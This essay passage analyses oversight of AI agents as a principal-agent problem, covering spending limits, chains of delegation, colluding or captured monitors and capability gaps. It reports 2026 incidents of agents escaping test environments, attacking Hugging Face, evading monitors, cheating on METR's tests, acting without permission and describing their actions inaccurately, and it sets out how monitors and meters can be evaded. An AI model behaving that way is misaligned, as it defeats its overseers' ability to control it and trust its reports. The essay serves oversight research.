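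The figure of 1.6% assumes that the layers fail independently, but some of them share weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both rely on staff who are willing to talk or unable to lie well, so a state that puts only loyal people on a secret project weakens both. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that rely on people, six layers with a 50% chance each of catching a violation would miss 25% of violations.

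### Each company verifies its own part

A violation can also go undetected even when every check works as intended. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer's records show an order through the user's account, the payment service's records show the charge, and the agent provider's records contain the instruction not to buy. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

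The purchase goes through because the user gave the agent general access to the account, perhaps weeks earlier. The retailer confirms that this access is valid and completes the sale. Only the agent provider knows about the instruction.

Luitel proposes attaching the limit to the task. The provider turns the request into a rule, the user approves it, and the provider signs a record linking the rule to the user's account, the agent and the job. The retailer checks that record before selling anything. Every company also files its part of the transaction under the same task reference, in a form that reveals later changes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system for purchases by AI agents, already records the limits a user approved and what each party was shown. The protocol does not specify who bears a loss or how long the companies must keep the evidence.

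This would stop the shirt order, because "do not buy" means the same at every shop. A limit on total spending is harder to enforce. If the user allows $30 for the whole task and the agent spends $25 at each of three shops, every shop sees a purchase within the limit, but the total is $75. A shared task reference would let an investigator add up the charges afterwards. To prevent the second purchase, the shops would have to reserve money from one common balance, as Khan's sub-agents did.

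The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051, 2026) would create some of these records by law. Senator Mark Warner, the only sponsor named in the official record, introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as pending there.

The bill covers agents that consumers use on large online platforms. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Their agents would have to follow users' instructions and keep auditable real-time records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or write standards for proving that a user had delegated authority to an agent and for recording what the agent did with it.

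The U.S. Senate discussion draft, which Warner released in June, would let an agent pass its authority to another company's AI system only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the second system would owe the user the same duties. The draft also defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month, so the workshop's steel merchant would almost certainly be too small to count.

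As Luitel points out, the bill would not expressly require evidence that connects the records of different companies. The agent's side would still keep the most detailed log, so the user would depend on a record written by the party under suspicion. NIST's standards might eventually connect these records, but its first proposed project on agent identity covers agents working inside an organisation and leaves out those from untrusted outside sources. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill also does not settle who pays when an agent with valid access does something the user never authorised.

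### Checking the checker

Oversight can break down between companies, as in the shirt case, but also within a single job when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the owner asks the workshop agent for a production schedule and sets a $5 spending limit. The workshop agent passes the job to a planning agent but leaves out the limit. The planning agent then spends $12 without disobeying any instruction it received.

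Tomašev and colleagues explain why such an omission can go unnoticed. People and AI systems have a *zone of indifference*, a range of instructions that they carry out without question. In a long chain, each agent may pass on a faulty instruction because nothing in it looks forbidden. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop when in doubt and challenge the request or ask a person. In the example, C would have to notice that the job lacks the usual budget and ask B for one.

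A person who oversees too many agents gets tired and makes mistakes, so Tomašev and colleagues propose that A check B's ability to check C instead of watching C directly. In the workshop, the owner could insert known overruns into the planning agent's records and count how many the workshop agent reports. If it reported 54 out of 60, the owner could be fairly confident that it catches at least 80% of overruns like those in the test.

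Even if B can catch overruns, A must still trust that B checks as carefully on ordinary days as in the test, that B reports what it finds, and that real overruns resemble the planted ones. A must also trust B to tell it about C, since a test of how well B supervises its known subcontractors cannot reveal a secret one.

Small losses in reporting add up along a chain of agents. Suppose each agent passes 90% of the overruns it learns of up the chain. The owner hears of 90% of overruns if there is one agent in between, 81% if there are two, and only 59% if there are five. The owner can avoid much of this loss by picking some of the lowest agent's jobs at random and comparing the bills for them directly with the report from the top of the chain. This *back-check* also gives the agents in between a reason to report accurately, because they don't know which jobs the owner will pick.

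### When the monitor sides with the monitored

A monitor that can detect a violation may still have a reason not to report it. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1986) analysed an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something the agent wants to keep from the principal. The supervisor cannot forge this proof but can hide it, and the agent can pay the supervisor to do so. To prevent this, the principal has to pay the supervisor at least as much for producing the proof as the agent would pay to hide it.

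In the inspection game, an agent that is caught loses $100, including the $10 it had gained. It would pay an auditor up to $100 to stay silent, so the owner has to offer the auditor more than that for reporting the surplus. If the owner raises the penalty to $990 in order to audit less often, the agent would pay up to $1,000. A heavy penalty therefore saves money on audits only if the auditor is hard to corrupt. Concealing a bribe may use up some of its value, which lets the owner offer the auditor a smaller reward.

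Tirole showed that the principal does not need contracts that lead to bribery, because some contract that leaves nothing to gain from bribery does at least as well. Supervision is still worth less than it would be if the supervisor could not be bribed. If the supervisor can forge evidence, a large reward for finding violations also creates a reason to invent them.

Even if an AI monitor has no use for money, it might go easy on an agent because its own training rewarded it for getting jobs finished. It might also overlook the agent's violations because both are copies of one model and misread the same evidence. Deliberate collusion would require a way to communicate, and operators cannot safely assume that none exists. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.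 More than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 carried out the attack. None of them was monitoring the others, so the incident shows only that a large group of agents can find a channel nobody intended them to have.

The best evidence on captured monitors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to commission environmental audits but could choose and pay the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

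- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent teams to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

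Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. It also compared only two ways of employing a single auditor and included no group of plants with several. Still, a second auditor chosen and paid by the same plant seems unlikely to have done much to correct the first.

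The U.S. Senate's discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act addresses who pays the checker, but goes less far than the Gujarat reform. Under the draft, the FTC could recognise independent bodies to certify that agents meet their duties, and certification would create a presumption of compliance that an accuser has to rebut. The draft excludes any certifier that a single agent provider or large platform owns or controls, or that earns most of its revenue from one. A certifier could still get all its income from the companies it assesses, for example a third from each of three providers. The draft does not require the FTC to assign certifiers at random or pay them from a common fund.

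### What independent monitors add

Despite these gaps, several monitors can be far better than one. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of honest months. If the owner uses three such monitors with independent errors and acts only when at least two agree, the detection rate rises to 90% and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%. Adjusting a single monitor's alarm threshold cannot improve both rates.

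Dividing oversight can also make bribery more expensive. Suppose silence is worth $100 to the agent, three auditors all know about the surplus, and the owner pays a reward to whichever auditor reports it first. Any of them could claim the reward, so the agent has to offer each of them at least that amount. A reward of $34 is enough to prevent bribery, because three bribes would cost at least $102, more than silence is worth. With only one auditor, the reward would have to exceed $100. This advantage disappears if the three auditors bargain as a group, because the agent then has to outbid only one reward.

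Having several monitors can protect the party being checked, too. If a checking device can also shut down chips, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. This prevents a single hostile or mistaken monitor from stopping the work, but it may let one monitor block a justified shutdown by withholding approval.

Inspectors may try less hard when they know that others are also checking the agent. If a lone inspector catches 90% of violations, two independent inspectors will together catch fewer than that if each one's own rate falls below 68%. The owner can discourage this by testing each inspector separately and paying each for what it finds.

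The owner could test whether the benefits of dividing oversight outweigh the gaps it creates by planting overruns and comparing two arrangements that cost the same and raise equally many false alarms. In one, a single monitor reads every record. In the other, three monitors divide the records between them and someone checks the total. A separate team that knows both arrangements would decide where and how to hide the overruns, including by spreading them across accounts and passing them through subcontractors. Divided oversight is the safer choice if it catches more overruns under the hiding method it handles worst than the single monitor catches under the method that it handles worst.

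The same trial could test whether the three monitors' errors are independent, provided that all three also examined a common set of records. If 300 overruns were planted in those records and each monitor missed 20% of them, independent monitors should all miss the same overrun only 0.8% of the time, or about two or three times in 300. If all three missed the same 30, they would share a blind spot, and a fourth monitor of the same kind would probably have it too.

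## Whether checking fails when the agent is more capable than its principal

Monitors can also share a blind spot because the agent reasons better than any of them. So far, the workshop agent has known more than the owner about steel and schedules, but the owner could understand each violation once somebody found it. An agent that plans better than everyone who checks it might break a limit in ways none of them would think to look for. Since 2019, writers on AI have disagreed about whether oversight of such an agent would fail or only require more resources.

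### Agency rents

An *agency rent* is what an agent gains because its principal, and the rival agents the principal could have chosen, cannot see everything it knows and does. It comes on top of what the principal must provide to get the work done. Suppose the workshop agent needs 1,700 kg of steel for the month's 1,000 parts, but draws its full 2,000 kg and keeps the rest for its own purposes. Its rent is 300 kg. If a rival offered to do the job with 1,800 kg, the agent would have to match the offer to keep the work, and its rent would fall to 100 kg.

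The principal can also lose without the agent gaining. If the agent wastes the 300 kg through bad scheduling, the owner is just as badly off, but the agent gets no rent. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, calls it *agency failure* when a principal gets less of what it wants from an agent, whether or not the agent profits.

### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's reply

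In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that people might lose control of automated systems gradually, without any one system seizing power. Machine learning is better at reaching goals people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals they cannot, such as fewer crimes. People would correct the measures for a while, until the systems became too complicated for them to see what needed correcting. An owner who rewards an agent for low reported steel use might get real savings in the first year, but by the fifth the reported figures might be low without any real savings.

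Christiano also worried that training would produce systems that seek influence, because performing well in training is one way to gain influence. He did not know how often this would happen. Such systems would be useful and look harmless until so many of them failed together that people could not recover. To suppress them, people would need an "epistemic advantage", a better understanding of the situation than the systems have. If they lost it, they would have to automate the checking, and training might make the automated checkers seek influence too.

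Hanson replied that this did not fit the research on agency problems. He took the scenario to mean that rents and failures would grow so fast with capability that people would end up worse off than before. He found it more plausible that they grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose the workshop produces $10,000 of value a month and the agent takes 3%, leaving the owner $9,700. If a more capable agent produces $100,000 and still takes 3%, the owner keeps $97,000. The owner would be worse off with the more capable agent only if its share plus any waste it caused exceeded about 90% of the value.

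According to Hanson, economists have found that many things make agents harder to control, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, and agents being hard to replace or able to coordinate easily. They have not found that smarter agents are harder to control, all else being equal. Their models usually assume that agents never make reasoning mistakes, yet the agents' rents in these models are still modest.

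Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom. He suspects that the child does better, not worse, with more capable managers. But a young ruler usually has other capable adults at court who can watch the managers and report on them. The example is therefore reassuring about AI agents only if a person or system of similar ability is free to check them.

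There is little direct evidence on whether more capable models exploit their principals more. Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin-Men*, gave two OpenAI models a simple online shopping task, and both overrode their principal's objectives. The older model, GPT-3.5, varied its behavior more in response to changes in what each side knew, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier training. Two models and one task cannot establish a trend, and both models are now much less capable than current ones.

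### What the economic models leave out

In 2020 the researchers Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded that the economic models could not settle the question for either side. They asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents. He said ordinary rents would be enough, because AI systems could save them up and use them later to gain influence. The models don't cover that later use, because they measure only how much an agent takes.

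Carlier and Davidson also searched the literature and consulted specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so the agent can never do anything unforeseen. Economists can drop that assumption, but the bad outcome then follows almost directly from whatever they assume the principal doesn't know. A small change in the assumptions can also change which contract is best, so modest rents in one setting are poor evidence about rents in another.

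A defender of Hanson can answer that employers have always hired people who thought of things they had not, and that economists would have noticed if this regularly ruined the employers. This is good evidence about human agents, but it covers only the range of ability that people have, and courts and rival employees could usually limit the damage.

For resource limits, part of the question has a definite answer. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing time could take the place of wages in a model of AI agents, in which case the agent would collect its rent in the same resource that a budget limits. If *B* is the budget and *n* is the least that the task needs, a budget that holds keeps the rent to at most

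*B − n*,

however clever the agent is. In the workshop this is 300 kg when each part takes 1.7 kg of steel. If a more capable agent learns to cut each part from 1.2 kg and tells nobody, it rises to 800 kg. Greater capability can therefore increase the rent under a fixed limit, but cannot push it past the limit as long as the limit covers every route to the resource.

### Agents that are too fast to follow

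Even with a sound limit, someone may have to read what the agent did. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail for AI agents. Apart from the difficulty of penalising a program, the main problem is that agents may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and may make decisions that people cannot interpret. An agent that takes one action every two seconds takes 14,400 in an eight-hour shift. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each would need 40 hours.

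*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that monitoring stops being practical once it takes longer than doing the task. Some work would be hard to judge even with unlimited time, such as Kolt's example of the business decisions of an agent that runs an online shop. Kolt also cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see something close to a contradiction in asking people to supervise systems that are meant to outperform them.

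Another AI system could do the reading without getting tired, but *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* notes that a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose information in long inputs. A supervising model that read everything its sub-agents read would also repeat much of the work it had delegated. Kolt adds that people may entrust more to agents because they are monitored, so a monitor's failure would do more harm.

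Limits may also be hard to enforce, because an agent may run something too important to switch off, and a sufficiently capable agent might resist. However, Kolt thinks AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, whereas human agents more often cause it through disloyalty. An agent that overspends because it is confused by an unfamiliar task should overspend less as it improves. Greater capability may therefore reduce accidental overruns, though it may also make deliberate ones harder to find.

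### What an AI's principal can do that an employer cannot

Checking may still work when an AI agent is more capable than its principal, because the principal has powers that no employer has had over an employee. It can record everything the agent does, repeat a task from the same starting point, test thousands of copies and withdraw the agent's access at any moment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra in September, describes most of these in use. For Astra and similar models, the company monitors complete records of internal runs, including the reasoning that the model writes down as it works. The model has to pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use it. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent.

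Copies are especially useful against hidden information. The owner could give ten copies of the workshop agent the same simulated order book, each with a different steel limit between 1,500 kg and 2,400 kg. If every copy with at least 1,700 kg finishes 1,000 good parts, the owner learns without asking the agent that a 2,000 kg limit is too generous. Testing can also bound how often copies break the limit. If they ran for 3,000 simulated months and never exceeded it, the owner could be 95% confident that they would exceed it in fewer than one month in a thousand.

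That confidence carries over to real work only if the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, observed "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment during its tests. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* describes the danger as a form of hidden information, in which an agent conceals what it is like until it has gained trust and authority. Running more tests that such an agent can recognise as tests would not expose it.

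Withdrawing access also takes longer than one might expect. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI took much longer to notice when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the break-in to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious internal activity to 19 July.

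These delays matter most when nothing else stops the agent. If a press makes 60 parts an hour and its owner takes two and a half hours to react to an alarm, the press may make 150 surplus parts. The counter that cuts the power at 1,000 strokes would prevent any surplus.

### Why a count can stay easy to check

The owner needs to be able to plan almost as well as the agent to judge whether a production plan is the best one available, but can count the finished parts without that ability. The counter on the press adds one per stroke however skilled the planner is, and the effort of counting grows with the number of parts, not with the agent's intelligence. Hanson's young ruler could likewise count the sacks in the royal granary without understanding any of the treasurer's investments.

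An overseer can check a quantity limit without the epistemic advantage that Christiano describes if the counter works, everything passes through it and the owner has defined the right unit. But a more capable agent can make each of these conditions harder to meet.

The routes are probably the hardest to secure, because the agent needs only one that the owner has missed. Suppose the agent knows *n* ways to obtain or use steel, and the owner has metered each of them with an independent probability *c*. The chance that at least one is unmetered is

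*1 − c<sup>n</sup>*.

At *c* = 95%, an agent that knows three routes has a 14% chance of finding one open. An agent that knows 20 has a 64% chance, and one that knows 50 has a 92% chance. A more capable agent will probably think of more routes, and the extra ones are likely to be those the owner never considered. The owner can respond by reducing the number of routes. An agent that can act only through one account, one supplier and one press has few routes to try, however capable it is.

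The counter also has to be safe from tampering by the agent. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can discover unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Such a model may be able to alter a software meter that earlier agents could not, if it can reach the meter. A mechanical counter with no network connection would be much safer, as would a bank's own record of payments.

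The difficulty of judging the work returns when the owner has to define the unit or decide how much the task needs. If the agent argues that prototypes should not count as parts, or that this month's orders need 2,300 kg of steel, the owner has to assess a claim that the agent understands better than the owner does, and an agent that argues well might get its limit raised without breaking it.

### Three estimates from one set of tests

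METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on the definition. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed.

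| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test runs. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. The difficulty was detecting the attempts that broke the rules and deciding how to treat them, just as the workshop owner has to decide whether rejects and spares count as parts.

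These results show that a capable model may reach a measured target by a method its testers had forbidden. They don't show that Sol would exceed a token budget, because the rules it broke were about how to do a task. The testers caught many of the violations, but we can't tell from these runs how many they missed. Checking seems to remain difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR in November, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

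### Fewer alarms and less readable reasoning

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that OpenAI's internal monitoring found incidents, which the company then shared with METR. METR warned that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

Astra, which followed in September, makes the warning more pressing. OpenAI reports that Astra keeps within its authorised scope better than Sol and was flagged about half as often for more serious misbehaviour in the simulated tasks. But it also says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when testers push it to.

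The number of flags depends on how many violations occur and what share of them the monitors catch. If Sol commits 100 violations and the monitors catch 80%, they raise 80 flags. A fall to 40 could mean that Astra commits 50 violations and the monitors still catch 80%, or that Astra commits 100 and they catch only 40%. OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest that behaviour really improved, and its evidence on evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. But OpenAI cannot tell the two explanations apart from the flags alone. It would have to plant a known number of violations in both models' records and compare how many its monitors caught.

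Future designs may make the reasoning harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses *looped Transformers*, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. If that happened, a press counter would still work, because it doesn't rely on the reasoning, but an owner who wanted to know whether the agent had understated its need for steel would lose one of the few sources of evidence.

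Outside evaluators usually see less than the developer does. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR says that company review did not change its conclusions in either case. Still, this arrangement is weak for finding hidden violations, because evaluators cannot look for anything the company has left out. METR considers it impossible for ordinary pre-release testing to rule out that models are simply getting better at evading monitors, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

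### Limits on scope and limits on quantity

A *scope limit* restricts which actions and tools an agent may use (e.g. "buy only from approved merchants"), while a *quantity limit* restricts how much it may make or consume (e.g. "use at most 2,000 kg"). Most of the incidents of 2026 concern scope limits.

The clearest example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October but shelved in September after internal tests. Mint reports that the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, and that OpenAI finds it hard to make a model this persistent while keeping it in scope.

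The same trade-off could arise with a budget. An agent that has learned to push through obstacles may treat a spent budget as another obstacle. This is an inference, because the reports describe no test in which the model exceeded a numerical limit. They also describe a model that its developer tested and decided not to release, which counts in favour of testing as well as against the model.

Some breaches of scope involve almost no resources. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. A token meter would have recorded only the tokens for a few ordinary pages of code. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as saying the behaviour may have come from training the model to resist malicious instructions.

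But a breach of scope can also defeat a quantity limit by opening a route that nobody meters. When the agent in the September incident reached a public chatbot, any computing the chatbot did for it ran on another company's machines, so a meter on OpenAI's own training run would not have counted it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, Hindustan Times reports. If he is right, this case comes closest of these to an agent taking a resource that its principal meant to control. The newspaper gives no figure for how much computing the agents used or for any budget they exceeded.

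### An experiment with a widening gap

Hanson and Christiano expect different results as the gap in ability grows, so an experiment could vary the gap and keep the rest fixed. Researchers would take a series of models from one developer, from weak to strong, and have each run the same simulated workshop. One overseer would check them all, with the same tools and number of hours for each. Each agent would have a quantity limit of 1,000 parts and a scope limit naming the suppliers it could use. The agents would earn more reward for more output, so they could gain by breaking a limit.

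A sealed record, which neither agent nor overseer could read, would show what each agent had actually done. Some agents might never break a limit, so the researchers would instruct a random half of the copies to break one and hide it. They would analyse the other half separately to learn how often agents break limits and hide it without being told to. To distinguish a 5% miss rate from a 10% one, they would need about 430 violations of each kind for each model.

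If undetected losses stay at about the same share of the value produced as the models improve, Hanson's guess of proportional growth is right for this setting. A steadily rising share would support Christiano. The results might also differ between the two limits, with the overseer still catching surplus parts reliably but increasingly missing purchases from forbidden suppliers. In that case, the owner should turn scope limits into quantities wherever possible, for instance by giving the agent a payment card that works only at approved merchants and counting what leaves the account.

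The researchers should then repeat the trial with an unmetered supplier hidden in the simulation. If only the strongest models found it, the good results for counting would hold only for owners who had found every supply route themselves. A third version would replace the overseer with an AI monitor one generation behind the agent, because that is often the best a principal can get when a new model appears.
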